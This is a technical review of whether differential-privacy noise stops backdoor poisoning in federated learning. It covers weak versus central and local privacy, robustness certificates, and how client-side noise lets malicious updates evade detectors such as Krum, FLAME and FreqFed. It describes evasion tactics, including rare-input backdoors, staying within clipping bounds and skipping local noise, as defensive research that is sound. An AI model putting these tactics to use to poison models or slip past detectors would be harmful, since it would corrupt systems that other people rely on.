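A server that adds noise for privacy chooses $\sigma$ and the number of rounds to keep the total $\varepsilon$ below a target. It can also ignore the target, add a little noise, and check whether backdoors fail. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tried this second approach in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and called it "weak" differential privacy. They say that their goal was to prevent attacks and that reasonable privacy usually requires more noise.

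Their test used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each. The server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s written by certain people as 1s, typically 30 people with about 300 images between them. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same people, which earlier tests hadn't allowed. The attacker knew the clipping bound and trained its model so that the update would stay within that bound even after being scaled up.

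With one malicious client in every round, a clipping bound of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. About 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, so this bound left most honest updates unchanged. A bound of 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but Sun and colleagues weakened it considerably by adding Gaussian noise, again with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

How much noise they added is unclear. They report a variance of 0.025 per coordinate in the text but a standard deviation of 0.025 in the caption of the corresponding figure. If the server added the noise to the average of 30 updates, these correspond to noise multipliers of about 0.95 and 0.15, respectively.

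At $\sigma = 0.95$, the noise is close to the $\sigma = 1$ that McMahan and colleagues considered for private training, and an observer who knew that a client took part in a round could tell with about 70% accuracy whether its update was in the sum. At $\sigma = 0.15$, the observer would almost never be wrong. The name "weak" and the description of the noise as small suggest the lower value.

At that value, the noise can't have worked by masking the attacker's update. One malicious client among 30 can move the average by up to $5/30 \approx 0.17$ along its chosen direction in a single round, almost seven times the noise. The noise in other directions may have mattered more. It disturbs both the digit task and the backdoor every round, and 29 honest clients repair the digit task together, while the attacker can repair its backdoor by at most 0.17 per round. Some of the honest clients' 7s would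 also have counteracted the backdoor directly. Sun and colleagues didn't separate these effects.

An attacker would also need to control about 113 of the 3,383 clients to average one malicious client per round. When less than 1% of clients were malicious, the attack was much less effective, even without a defense.

### Backdoors that honest clients don't contradict

A year later, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with backdoors for rare inputs. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, having chosen a standard image set that contains no such photographs. For digits, they labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s. Hardly any honest client has such images, so honest training does little to remove the backdoor ($r$ is close to zero).

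They also proved a result that helps explain why a small change to the model can be enough to plant a backdoor. In a fully connected network, under a technical condition on the training data, if small changes to certain inputs can fool the model, then a correspondingly small change to one layer's parameters can plant a backdoor for those inputs. Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool with small input changes.

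In the tests of defenses, one malicious client took part in every tenth round. In the strongest versions of the attack, the client trained on a mixture of ordinary and rare examples and repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance of the server's model. These versions got past clipping, several forms of robust aggregation, and weak differential privacy.

However, the noise in these tests was very weak. Wang and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.005. The airplane task had ten clients per round and a clipping bound of 2. If the same bound applied when they added noise, a standard deviation of 0.005 on the average means a noise multiplier of 0.025, a sixth of even the lower reading for Sun and colleagues. A single malicious client could then move the model by up to 40 times the noise's standard deviation in one round. We can therefore infer little about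 noise chosen for privacy from the failure of this noise against a backdoor.

In a further experiment on the airplanes, Wang and colleagues found that enough noise stopped the backdoor but also lowered the model's accuracy, both overall and on ordinary airplanes. Accuracy fell most on correctly labeled Southwest planes, which ten honest clients held. Few clients hold rare examples, so noise more easily erases what the model learns from them, whether those clients are attackers or honest.

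Their other results support the idea that resistance from honest clients and training time both matter. The backdoor weakened on all five tasks when honest clients held some of the rare pictures with correct labels, although it remained fairly strong when they held half of those pictures. Without that resistance, an attacker that took part in only a small share of rounds still planted its backdoor if training went on long enough. The $a\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ calculation suggests that the same would happen with noise, but more slowly.

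### Noise chosen for privacy

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) tested whether noise that gives actual privacy also stops backdoors. They used handwritten digits, small photographs, Reddit comments and tweets, and varied the number of clients and attackers.

In the paper's central version, the server adds noise to the average of the clipped updates, keeps a running total of the privacy loss, and ends training when the total reaches a limit. This also limits $T$, and so the time an attacker has to build up a backdoor. The paper's text assigns clipping to the server, but its pseudocode assigns it to the client, and a malicious client could skip it.

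In the local version, each client trains with DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that clips the contribution of each training example and adds noise at every step. This gives only sample-level privacy, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives a client much less protection than it does in the central version.

The main comparison used the digits, with 2,400 clients, of which the server picked 1% per round. One attacker carried out the backdoor attack.

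| Defense | Who adds noise | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 88% |
| Clipping only | Nobody | 37% |
| Weak differential privacy | The server | 16% |
| Local privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | Every client, including the attacker | 10% |
| Central privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | The server | 6% |

Both forms of differential privacy did better than the two defenses taken from Sun and colleagues, but the ranking depends partly on tuning. Naseri and colleagues report that a clipping bound of 3 cut backdoor accuracy from 89% to 5% in the original experiment. That is as good as their result under central differential privacy, and it needs no noise. Their attack also relied on scaling up an update, which clipping counters well, so some of the improvement under central differential privacy probably comes from clipping.

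The central result is better than the privacy guarantee requires. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the guarantee allows one client to make an outcome up to about 20 times as likely. If the model would misread 1% of the backdoor inputs without an attack, an attacker controlling one client could raise this to roughly 20% without violating the guarantee.

Naseri and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy on the digits as limited under both forms of privacy. Small federations fare worse under central privacy because the noise on the average is $\sigma S/m$, which is ten times as large with ten clients as with a hundred. In a separate ten-client experiment on leaks of private information, a model that classified faces by gender was right only 57% of the time at $\varepsilon = 4.7$ and 83% at $\varepsilon = 8.1$. For a group of hospitals, noise strong enough to stop a backdoor may also make the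 model too inaccurate to be useful.

Naseri and colleagues also confirmed that weak differential privacy didn't stop an attacker from inferring facts about the clients' data, even where it weakened the backdoor. They explain that the server adds noise in each round without accounting for earlier rounds, so the privacy loss keeps growing.

### When the attacker leaves out its own noise

Under local privacy, the attacker runs the noisy training on its own device, so it can turn the noise off. Naseri and colleagues found that when honest clients used local privacy and the attackers didn't, the backdoor could become more accurate than with no defense.

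The 10% in the table thus applies to an attacker that follows the privacy rules, and so learns a poor backdoor from clipped and noisy gradients. An attacker that ignores those rules can send a backdoor that clipping and noise haven't weakened. Honest clients still train with noise, which probably makes them worse at correcting the model and would mean a smaller $r$ in the calculation above.

Central privacy doesn't have this weakness, because the server adds the noise after the attacker has sent its update. The two versions had similar results in the table, at 10% and 6%, but only the central figure still applies if the attacker controls its own software.

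### Later tests

An experiment in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) supports the finding about opting out. Clients trained with sample-level DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$, a stricter setting than Naseri and colleagues used. With no other defense, attackers who skipped the noise reached a success rate close to 100%, while those who applied it did far worse. Local noise at a strict privacy level therefore gives almost no protection by itself unless something forces malicious clients to add it.

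Weak differential privacy has since become a standard defense to test new attacks against. *DOPA* (2025) presents a backdoor that a single client can plant and tests it against 13 ways of combining updates, one of which uses clipping and noise in the style of Sun and colleagues. Such tests show whether an attack withstands a small amount of noise, but not how it would perform against noise chosen for a given $\varepsilon$, which may be many times stronger.

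Larger models may not tolerate that much noise. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies attacks by a dishonest server on federated training of large language models. In one experiment, each client clips its update to length 5 and adds noise. Training remained stable only up to a noise multiplier of 0.0001, and even at that level the model became clearly worse. The paper describes this as light noise, not a practical privacy defense.

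The same noise would have almost no effect on a malicious client's push. When $m$ clients each add noise of $\sigma S$, the noise on the average is $\sigma S/\sqrt{m}$. In a round of ten clients, one malicious client could push the model about 3,000 times as far along its chosen direction as the noise does. In the digit experiments, some noise levels weakened a backdoor and still left a usable model, but in this language-model setup, training broke down long before the noise was large enough to weaken a backdoor.

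## When differential privacy proves robustness

A defense that stops every attack in an experiment may still fail against an untested one. A certificate is a proof that no attack by up to a stated number of clients, tested or not, can change the model's answer to a given input. Xie and colleagues derive such certificates from differential privacy alone, using the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of the training run and the model's confidence in its answer.

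The main version uses central differential privacy with a server that does the clipping itself, so malicious clients can send anything.

### One malicious client

Because of the noise and the random choice of clients, training on the same data can produce many different models. Let $f_c$ be the confidence, between 0 and 1, that one such model gives to class $c$ for a fixed input $x$. Let $F_c(D)$ be the average of $f_c$ over the models that training on the data $D$ could produce. The certified prediction is the class with the highest average confidence, called A, and the runner-up is called B.

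For any random quantity between 0 and 1, the average equals the probability of exceeding a threshold $a$, added up over all thresholds:

$$F_c(D) = \int_0^1 \Pr[f_c(M(D), x) > a]\,da$$

Whether a model's confidence exceeds $a$ depends only on the model, so differential privacy bounds how much one client can change that probability. If $D'$ differs from $D$ by one client, then

$$F_c(D) \le \int_0^1 \left(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f_c(M(D'), x) > a] + \delta\right)da = e^{\varepsilon}F_c(D') + \delta$$

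The same inequality holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Let $D$ be the clean data and $D'$ the poisoned data, and write $F_A$ and $F_B$ for the clean averages. The attacker can push A's confidence down to $(F_A - \delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$ at worst, and can push B's up to at most $e^{\varepsilon}F_B + \delta$. Class A still wins if the first number is larger than the second, which means

$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon}F_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

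The exponent is $2\varepsilon$ because the attack may lower A and raise B at the same time. Every other class starts no higher than B, so the condition covers those classes too.

Suppose the average confidence is 99% for A and 1% for B, and $\delta$ is too small to matter. The condition becomes $e^{2\varepsilon} < 99$, so certifying this prediction against one client requires an $\varepsilon$ below about 2.3.

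### Several malicious clients

For $k$ malicious clients, group privacy replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and multiplies $\delta$ by $(e^{k\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$. After substituting both and multiplying through by $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, the condition simplifies to

$$F_A(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta > e^{2k\varepsilon}\left(F_B(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta\right)$$

Solving for $k$ shows that the prediction is safe against any number of clients below

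$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.63$, $\delta = 0.0029$, $F_A = 0.997$ and $F_B = 0.003$, the fraction is about 159 and $K$ is about 4.0. Even if every possible model were completely certain of class A, so that $F_A = 1$ and $F_B = 0$, the fraction would be about 304 and $K$ only about 4.5. The limit comes from $\delta$, which grows with group size until it exceeds any margin.

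$K$ is a number of clients, and a larger federation raises it only if its $\varepsilon$ is lower. McMahan and colleagues calculated an $\varepsilon$ of 1.28 for a thousand rounds with a million clients. For a prediction with 99% confidence in one class and 1% in another, that gives a $K$ of about 1.8. The certificate would cover only one malicious phone among the million, so it wouldn't apply to an attacker with a hundred phones.

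### A limit on how well the attack can work

An older guarantee limits the attack's overall success but doesn't ensure that any single prediction stays the same. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proved it for training on one central dataset. The attacker tries to minimize a cost function $C$, which ranges from 0 to some maximum $\bar C$. For a backdoor, $C$ could be the model's average error on backdoor inputs when the attacker's chosen label counts as correct. $J(D)$ is the average of $C$ over all the models that training on dataset $D$ could produce. Xie and colleagues call this quantity attack inefficacy and extend the result to clients in federated learning.

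The proof uses the same integral as before, running up to $\bar C$ instead of 1. With $k$ malicious clients,

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D) - \frac{1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta\,\bar C$$

If $\delta = 0$, an attacker needs at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ clients to cut the cost by a factor of $\tau$. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, a tenfold cut takes at least four clients. The cost can never reach zero, however many clients the attacker controls. With $\delta = 0.0029$, the lower bound on the cost reaches zero at about nine clients, even if the clean model starts at the maximum cost. That is twice the limit of 4.5 for a fixed prediction, because here the attacker has only one quantity to change.

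Ma and colleagues also built attacks against two private learning methods. The attacks worked when they altered enough training items, but they did less damage than the bound allows. Xie and colleagues found the bound close to the measured value for a few malicious clients and looser for larger numbers. Scaling the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference, as expected when the server clips them.

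More noise always strengthened this guarantee in their experiments. But a stronger guarantee doesn't show that the model is useful, because a model that has learned almost nothing can also resist a backdoor. A certified prediction is harder to obtain because the model must already be confident in its answer.

### Digits, photographs and tweets

Xie and colleagues tested the certified predictions on three two-class tasks: telling MNIST's handwritten zeros from ones, telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR's small photographs, and sorting tweets from Sentiment140 (Sent140) into positive and negative. They trained many models at each noise level and looked for the $\varepsilon$ that certified the most clients.

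| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Best $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy at that $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 20 | 3 | 0.6298 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR | 200 | 40 | 1 | 0.1451 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Sent140 | 805 | 10 | 3 | 0.2238 | about 55% | 64.3% |

On MNIST, the best setting certified about four clients out of 200 and reduced accuracy only slightly. On the other two tasks, the setting that certified the most clients produced models not much more accurate than a coin toss. The CIFAR models were this inaccurate even though they started from a model trained without privacy on a related set of photographs.

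All of these runs lasted only one to three rounds, so the results don't show that a full-length training run, with its higher privacy loss, could certify as many clients.

The best $\varepsilon$ lies in the middle because $\varepsilon$ affects $K$ in two ways. A lower $\varepsilon$ limits each malicious client's influence more tightly, but it requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. The MNIST results below illustrate this. The fourth column uses clean accuracy as a rough stand-in for $F_A$ and the remainder for $F_B$. The last column assumes a model that always predicts with full confidence.

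| Noise multiplier $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Rough $K$ | $K$ at full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 99.7% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The rough $K$ peaks at the same $\varepsilon$ that worked best in the experiment. It stays below 4 because it describes a typical digit, while the count of about four applies to the digits the models were surest of. (Later in the paper, Xie and colleagues give a maximum of about five clients at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, which doesn't fit their statement that 0.6298 certified the most.)

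When Xie and colleagues gave clients different mixes of labels and different amounts of data, the models became less confident and the certificates covered fewer attackers. The best clipping method depended on the dataset. A fixed bound worked best on MNIST, and a bound set at the median update length worked best on the other two tasks.

### The proof against actual attacks

The models withstood real attacks much better than the certificates guarantee. In a separate CIFAR test at $\varepsilon = 0.5346$, two malicious clients attacked the training with four strategies. The certificate covered 37.75% of test images, meaning the clean model classified them correctly and two clients provably couldn't change the answer. Accuracy under attack never fell below 86.5%. With ten malicious clients, the certificate covered no images, yet accuracy was at least 84.65%. With plain averaging, accuracy fell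 to about 51% when ten clients multiplied their backdoor updates by 100.

Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum reached similar accuracy in the same test, but that result holds only for the attacks Xie and colleagues tried. For the 37.75% of images, no attack by any two clients could do more damage.

The gap between proof and experiment could mean that stronger attacks exist or that the proven bound is loose. Newer certificates, described below, suggest that a loose bound explains much of the gap.

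### What the certificate covers

The certified prediction depends on an average over all possible training runs, which nobody can calculate exactly. Xie and colleagues estimated it by training 1,000 models. Each run uses the clients' data again, so simply adding the privacy losses gives a total 1,000 times that of one model. At the best MNIST setting, the total $\varepsilon$ is about 630 and the total $\delta$ is 2.9. Since no probability exceeds 1, a $\delta$ above 1 gives no privacy guarantee.

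The robustness proof still uses the $\varepsilon$ of a single run, so the certificate remains valid even though privacy is lost. A server can train fewer models, but its estimate will be less certain. With 1,000 models and 99% confidence, the standard correction subtracts about 0.048 from the estimate of $F_A$ and adds the same amount to that of $F_B$. Even if all 1,000 models predicted the same class with complete confidence, this would reduce $K$ at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ from 4.5 to about 2.3. On CIFAR, Xie and colleagues also tried 70 models at $\varepsilon = 0.1451$ and certified about four clients at only 80% confidence. The total $\varepsilon$ was about 10, and the $\delta$ values added up to 0.2.

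An operator that trains and releases a single model keeps the privacy guarantee but gets a weaker robustness guarantee. The attack can raise the probability that this model gives a particular wrong answer by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, plus the $\delta$ term, but the model may still give that answer.

The server calibrates its noise to one client joining or leaving, so the resulting $\varepsilon$ covers malicious clients that join an otherwise honest federation. But in the attack that Xie and colleagues describe, the number of clients stays at $N$ and $k$ of them turn malicious. Each replacement counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the MNIST certificate covers two malicious clients instead of four. The limit is four if the poisoned model is compared with the one that would have resulted without the attackers, and two if it is compared with the one that would have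 resulted had they behaved honestly.

The certificate applies to one fixed test input. For a backdoor with a visual mark, that input is the picture with the mark on it, which the defender usually doesn't know in advance. Xie and colleagues calculated their certified accuracy on clean pictures, so it shows that attackers can't spoil those predictions, but it doesn't limit the attack success rate on marked pictures.

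The same formulas work with sample-level privacy, in which case $k$ counts poisoned training examples instead of malicious clients. Xie and colleagues tested this with ten clients, as in a group of hospitals, and each client trained with DP-SGD. On MNIST, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3593 certified the most examples and left accuracy at 99.57%. At about $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the certificate covered up to 12 poisoned examples. User-level privacy at a similar $\varepsilon$ covered five clients with about 250 examples each, or roughly 1,250 examples.

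The sample-level certificate also requires the attackers to clip and add noise as instructed. Xie and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that phones often run a fixed training program that the user doesn't write. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who mislabels photographs in an unmodified app. But a Byzantine client can ignore the program, in which case the certificate no longer applies.

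### Privacy budgets in deployed systems

Few published privacy budgets are close to the values in these experiments. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) gives a user-level guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8.9$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ for the Spanish model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. The model dates from 2022, when Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) described it as the first production neural network known to the company to be trained directly on user data with a published formal guarantee.

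At $\varepsilon = 8.9$, the formula certifies a prediction against one client only if the top word's confidence is more than $e^{17.8}$ (about 54 million) times the runner-up's. No realistic next-word prediction meets that condition. Because the phones clip their own updates, the guarantee may not cover a malicious phone.

The $\delta$ in this budget is far stricter than in the experiments. With 200 clients, Xie and colleagues used 0.0029, which is more than half of $1/N$ and looser than Geyer and colleagues recommend. At the same noise level, a stricter $\delta$ means a higher $\varepsilon$, so part of the difference between 8.9 and 0.63 comes only from the choice of $\delta$.

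Other published values of $\varepsilon$ are lower but protect less, because each covers only a short period of a user's data. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for one week of a user's data in Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics about how people travel. Someone who contributes for ten weeks counts as a group of ten, with an $\varepsilon$ of 20. Another entry lists an $\varepsilon$ of 2.64 per user and day. Both values are close to the 2.3 that certifies one client in the earlier example, but they apply to statistics instead of trained models, and a poisoner could keep sending false data for months, well beyond the day or week each value covers.

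### Certificates from a noisy model

*CRFL* (2021), by some of the same researchers, obtains a certificate without using a privacy guarantee. The server averages the updates without clipping them individually. It then scales down the whole model if its length exceeds a bound $B$ and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter:

$$w \leftarrow w \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{B}{\lVert w \rVert_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

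After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote of their predictions on each input. Adding the same kind of noise to a clean and a poisoned model makes small differences between them matter less.

This takes only one training run, while the privacy-based certificate needed up to 1,000. The server also uses only the average of the updates, so it could leave secure aggregation on. But the certificate is narrower. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) explains that it gives each test input a radius and guarantees the prediction only if the attacker's changes to the training data are smaller than that radius. The certificate by Xie and colleagues holds no matter what each of the $k$ clients does.

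*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* also tested *CRFL* against a backdoor attack called F3BA. When the noise was strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds, the model lost nearly half of its accuracy. The attack may have been larger than the certified radius, so this result doesn't contradict the proof. But it suggests that a useful model will often have a certified radius too small to protect it from a determined attacker.

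Xie and colleagues mention another method, which needs no noise. The server trains, for example, 500 models on different subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote. A few malicious clients are in only some of the subsets, so they can change only some of the votes. This method also requires many training runs.

### Tighter proofs

A training run with a given amount of noise satisfies many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once, because a larger $\varepsilon$ goes with a smaller $\delta$. The formula for $K$ uses just one pair. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses all of them. Let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest $\delta$ that holds at each $\varepsilon$ for the whole group of attackers. Class A provably wins if

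$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(F_A - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - F_B - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) > 1$$

The first term is the lowest confidence that A can have after the attack. The second is the lowest combined confidence of all classes except B. If the two add up to more than 1, A must still have higher confidence than B.

Part of the improvement needs no new privacy analysis. With only two classes, A wins as long as B stays below one half, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the attacker lowers A and raises B separately. In the worked example, B starts at 0.003, and group privacy keeps it below one half for up to six clients, whereas the original formula certified four with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The newer condition includes this step because it also allows negative values of $\varepsilon$.

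The rest comes from calculating a group's effect directly. The paper studies central training in which each example enters a batch at random with probability $\gamma$. If the attacker adds $r$ examples, a random number of them land in a given batch, and each of those shifts the sum by at most one clipping bound. The proof uses the exact mixture over that random number. Additions and removals have different effects, so the proof checks all $R + 1$ ways to divide $R$ changes between them. The paper also reports an error in a certificate that Liu and others published in 2023. Their calculation didn't let the largest possible shift grow with the number of poisoned examples.

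The same mathematics would apply to federated learning, with clients in place of examples, if the server clips the updates and selects each client independently. For the MNIST run with $\sigma = 1.8$, three rounds and a 10% chance of selection, adding ten malicious clients could then lower an average confidence of 0.997 to about 0.9 at worst, which would still leave class A well ahead of the other classes. Group privacy multiplies one client's $\varepsilon$ by ten, which doesn't account for most of the ten attackers being absent in any given round.

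The Gboard budget also gives a stronger guarantee under this analysis. Google Research also reports the budget as $\rho = 0.81$ in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant suited to Gaussian noise. That corresponds to $\mu = \sqrt{2\rho} \approx 1.27$ in Gaussian differential privacy. One client that clips its update could then not overturn any prediction with an average confidence above about 90%. The guarantee based on a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ had required the runner-up to be 54 million times less likely than the top word.

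Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences*, address the marked picture at test time. Their attacker can alter a limited number of training examples and the test input, each by a limited amount. The defense trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to the training pictures, their labels and the test input. The 2026 certificate based on privacy profiles can also include noise on the test input. Both certificates cover changes only up to a fixed size, which may include a small, faint mark but excludes a large, bright one.

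Both papers study training on one central dataset. In federated learning, the server could add noise to test inputs and choose random subsets of clients, but it has no access to the training images. It would have to rely on clients, including malicious ones, to add noise to those images.

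## How client-side noise hides malicious updates from detectors

Privacy noise can hide a malicious update from a detector only if clients add the noise before sending their updates. Under central differential privacy, the server can inspect the updates before it adds noise. That noise ends up in the next model, but every client starts the next round from the same noisy copy, so the noise doesn't blur the differences between their updates.

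Under secure aggregation, a detector cannot compare individual clients' updates, with or without noise. Noise hiding malicious updates is therefore a problem when the server sees each client's update, as it can under local differential privacy, or under sample-level privacy when each client trains with DP-SGD.

### How much noise hides an update

Malicious clients trying to plant the same backdoor tend to send similar updates, and many detectors look for that similarity. In the extreme case, two of them compute the same update $u$. Suppose $u$ has length 1 and each client adds independent noise, $z_1$ or $z_2$, with standard deviation $\tau$ in each of the $d$ coordinates before sending it.

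The dot product of $u + z_1$ and $u + z_2$ is 1 on average, because the terms that contain noise average zero. The squared length of each noisy update is about $1 + d\tau^2$. The expected cosine between them is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{1 + d\tau^2}$$

The cosine between unrelated updates isn't exactly zero either. For two random vectors in $d$ dimensions, it varies around zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.001 for a model with a million parameters. A detector can recognise the identical pair only if the pair's cosine clearly exceeds this variation.

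| Noise per coordinate, $\tau$ | Length of the noise vector | Expected cosine | Ratio to chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0099 | about 10 |
| 0.032 | 32 | 0.001 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.0001 | about 0.1 |

The pair still stands out when the noise vector is ten times as long as the update, because the small agreement in each coordinate adds up over a million coordinates. When the noise is a hundred times as long, the agreement is no longer detectable. The transition occurs at $\tau \approx d^{-1/4}$, where the noise is about $d^{1/4}$ times as long as the update.

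User-level local differential privacy is far beyond that point. If a client clips its update to length $S$ and adds noise of $\sigma S$ per coordinate, then $\tau = 1$ at $\sigma = 1$, and the ratio in the last column drops to 0.001.

A server can recover some of the signal by combining comparisons. Six malicious clients form 15 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the chance variation by a factor of almost four. The server can also add up each client's updates over many rounds. If the malicious clients always push in the same direction, $R$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by $\sqrt{R}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, ten rounds bring the ratio back to about 1, while at $\tau = 1$ it takes a thousand. The server could build up that history with ten hospitals that take part in every round, but not with phones that each take part once or twice.

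Sample-level noise is usually weaker. In DP-SGD, the client averages over the $b$ examples in a batch, so with noise multiplier $\sigma$ the noise per coordinate is $\sigma/b$ times the averaged gradient's maximum length. The noise therefore hides less when a client holds more data.

Whether a detector exposes an attacker that leaves out the noise depends on what the detector measures. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a million parameters, two honest updates are about 141 apart, since both contain noise. A noiseless malicious update is only about 100 from each honest one, and two identical malicious updates are at distance zero. Krum favours updates with close neighbours, so it would select the malicious ones. A detector that compares angles could reject them, because their cosines with each other would be 1 while cosines between other pairs would be near zero.

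### Early attacks that used the noise

*DeSMP* (Hossain, Islam and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who controls the server or the connection to it, rather than a client. To make the model less accurate overall, the attacker replaces the privacy noise with noise whose average is slightly off zero. On household electricity data, stronger privacy gave this attacker more room. Because the change is small, Hossain and colleagues inferred that the attack would escape detection, but they didn't run a detector against it.

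A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Analysis of the Differentially-Private Federated Learning in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2022), applied the idea to local differential privacy and smart-meter data. It reports that the attack lowered detection accuracy by 6.8% for a detector that checks update lengths, 12.6% for one that checks accuracy, and 13.8% for one that checks both.

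### Adding the noise or leaving it out

*Your Privacy My Cloak* contains the most detailed test of detectors on noisy updates. Its default setup has 120 clients, of which 30 take part in each round, and six of those 30 are malicious. Honest clients train with sample-level DP-SGD. The server has one of six detectors:

- Krum, which compares distances between updates
- FLAME, which compares angles
- FreqFed, which converts updates into frequencies, as one might with a sound recording, and groups them by their main components
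- MESAS, which combines six statistical measures
- DeepSight, which examines how each client's model behaves as well as its parameters
- FLShield, which asks clients to test candidate models on their own data and vote

The table below gives the results for MNIST's handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 5$. About half of each client's images were of one digit. The retention rate for malicious updates is listed first, followed by the rate for honest updates.

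| Detector | Retention, attackers add noise | Attack success | Retention, attackers skip noise | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | – | 100% |
| DeepSight | 100% / 100% | 96% | 4% / 100% | 11% |
| FLAME | 37% / 59% | 69% | 2% / 70% | 11% |
| FreqFed | 7% / 69% | 12% | 98% / 42% | 100% |
| Krum | 36% / 57% | 77% | 98% / 42% | 100% |
| MESAS | 88% / 78% | 80% | 89% / 95% | 100% |
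| FLShield | 37% / 40% | 82% | 45% / 44% | 92% |

No detector stopped both the attackers that added noise and those that didn't. DeepSight removed nearly every malicious update without noise but accepted all of those with it. FreqFed caught the attackers that added noise but favored updates from those that didn't. Krum's 98% fits the distance calculation above, in which noiseless updates are the closest to everyone else's.

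The retention rates also show when a detector no longer distinguishes malicious clients from benign ones. Krum's rates imply that it accepted about 16 of the 30 updates per round, and choosing that many at random would keep about 53% of both malicious and benign updates. FLShield kept malicious and benign updates at almost equal rates in both columns, so it discarded more than half of all updates without identifying the attackers.

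### Stronger privacy, weaker detection

More noise should mask malicious updates better, and the results for FreqFed and FLAME show this clearly. In the next table, the attackers add the same noise as honest clients, and only $\varepsilon$ changes.

| $\varepsilon$ | FreqFed retention | FreqFed attack success | FLAME retention | FLAME attack success | Attack success without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
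| 1 | 42% / 56% | 61% | 41% / 56% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | 7% / 69% | 12% | 37% / 59% | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 6% / 77% | 11% | 10% / 76% | 13% | 97% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, FreqFed and FLAME both removed at least nine in ten malicious updates and kept about three quarters of the honest ones. At $\varepsilon = 1$, their choices were not much better than random. FLAME's decline came mostly between $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, and FreqFed's came between $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

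Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 10 to 1 lowered the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points without a detector, but raised it by about 49 points with FreqFed. The extra noise weakened the backdoor somewhat but impaired the detector much more. At $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy on ordinary digits was 79% without a detector and 64% with FreqFed. A server that discards honest updates has fewer to average, so less of the noise cancels out.

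The simple calculation roughly predicts where the changeover occurs. Each of the 120 clients holds about 500 of the 60,000 training images. *Your Privacy My Cloak* lists noise multipliers of 45.2 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10.7 for $\varepsilon = 5$. For one training step, these give $\tau$ values of 0.09 and 0.02, respectively, or more if the gradient is shorter than the clipping bound. The threshold for a model with a million parameters, 0.032, lies between them. This is only a rough check, because clients run several steps before they report and the detectors use more than one cosine.

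Direct measurements of the updates agree with the calculation. Without privacy noise, pairs of malicious updates had high cosine similarities and small distances, which clearly distinguished them from pairs that included an honest update. When every client added noise, all the cosine similarities were close to zero and the distances for the two kinds of pairs overlapped. When only the malicious clients left out the noise, their updates remained closely aligned.

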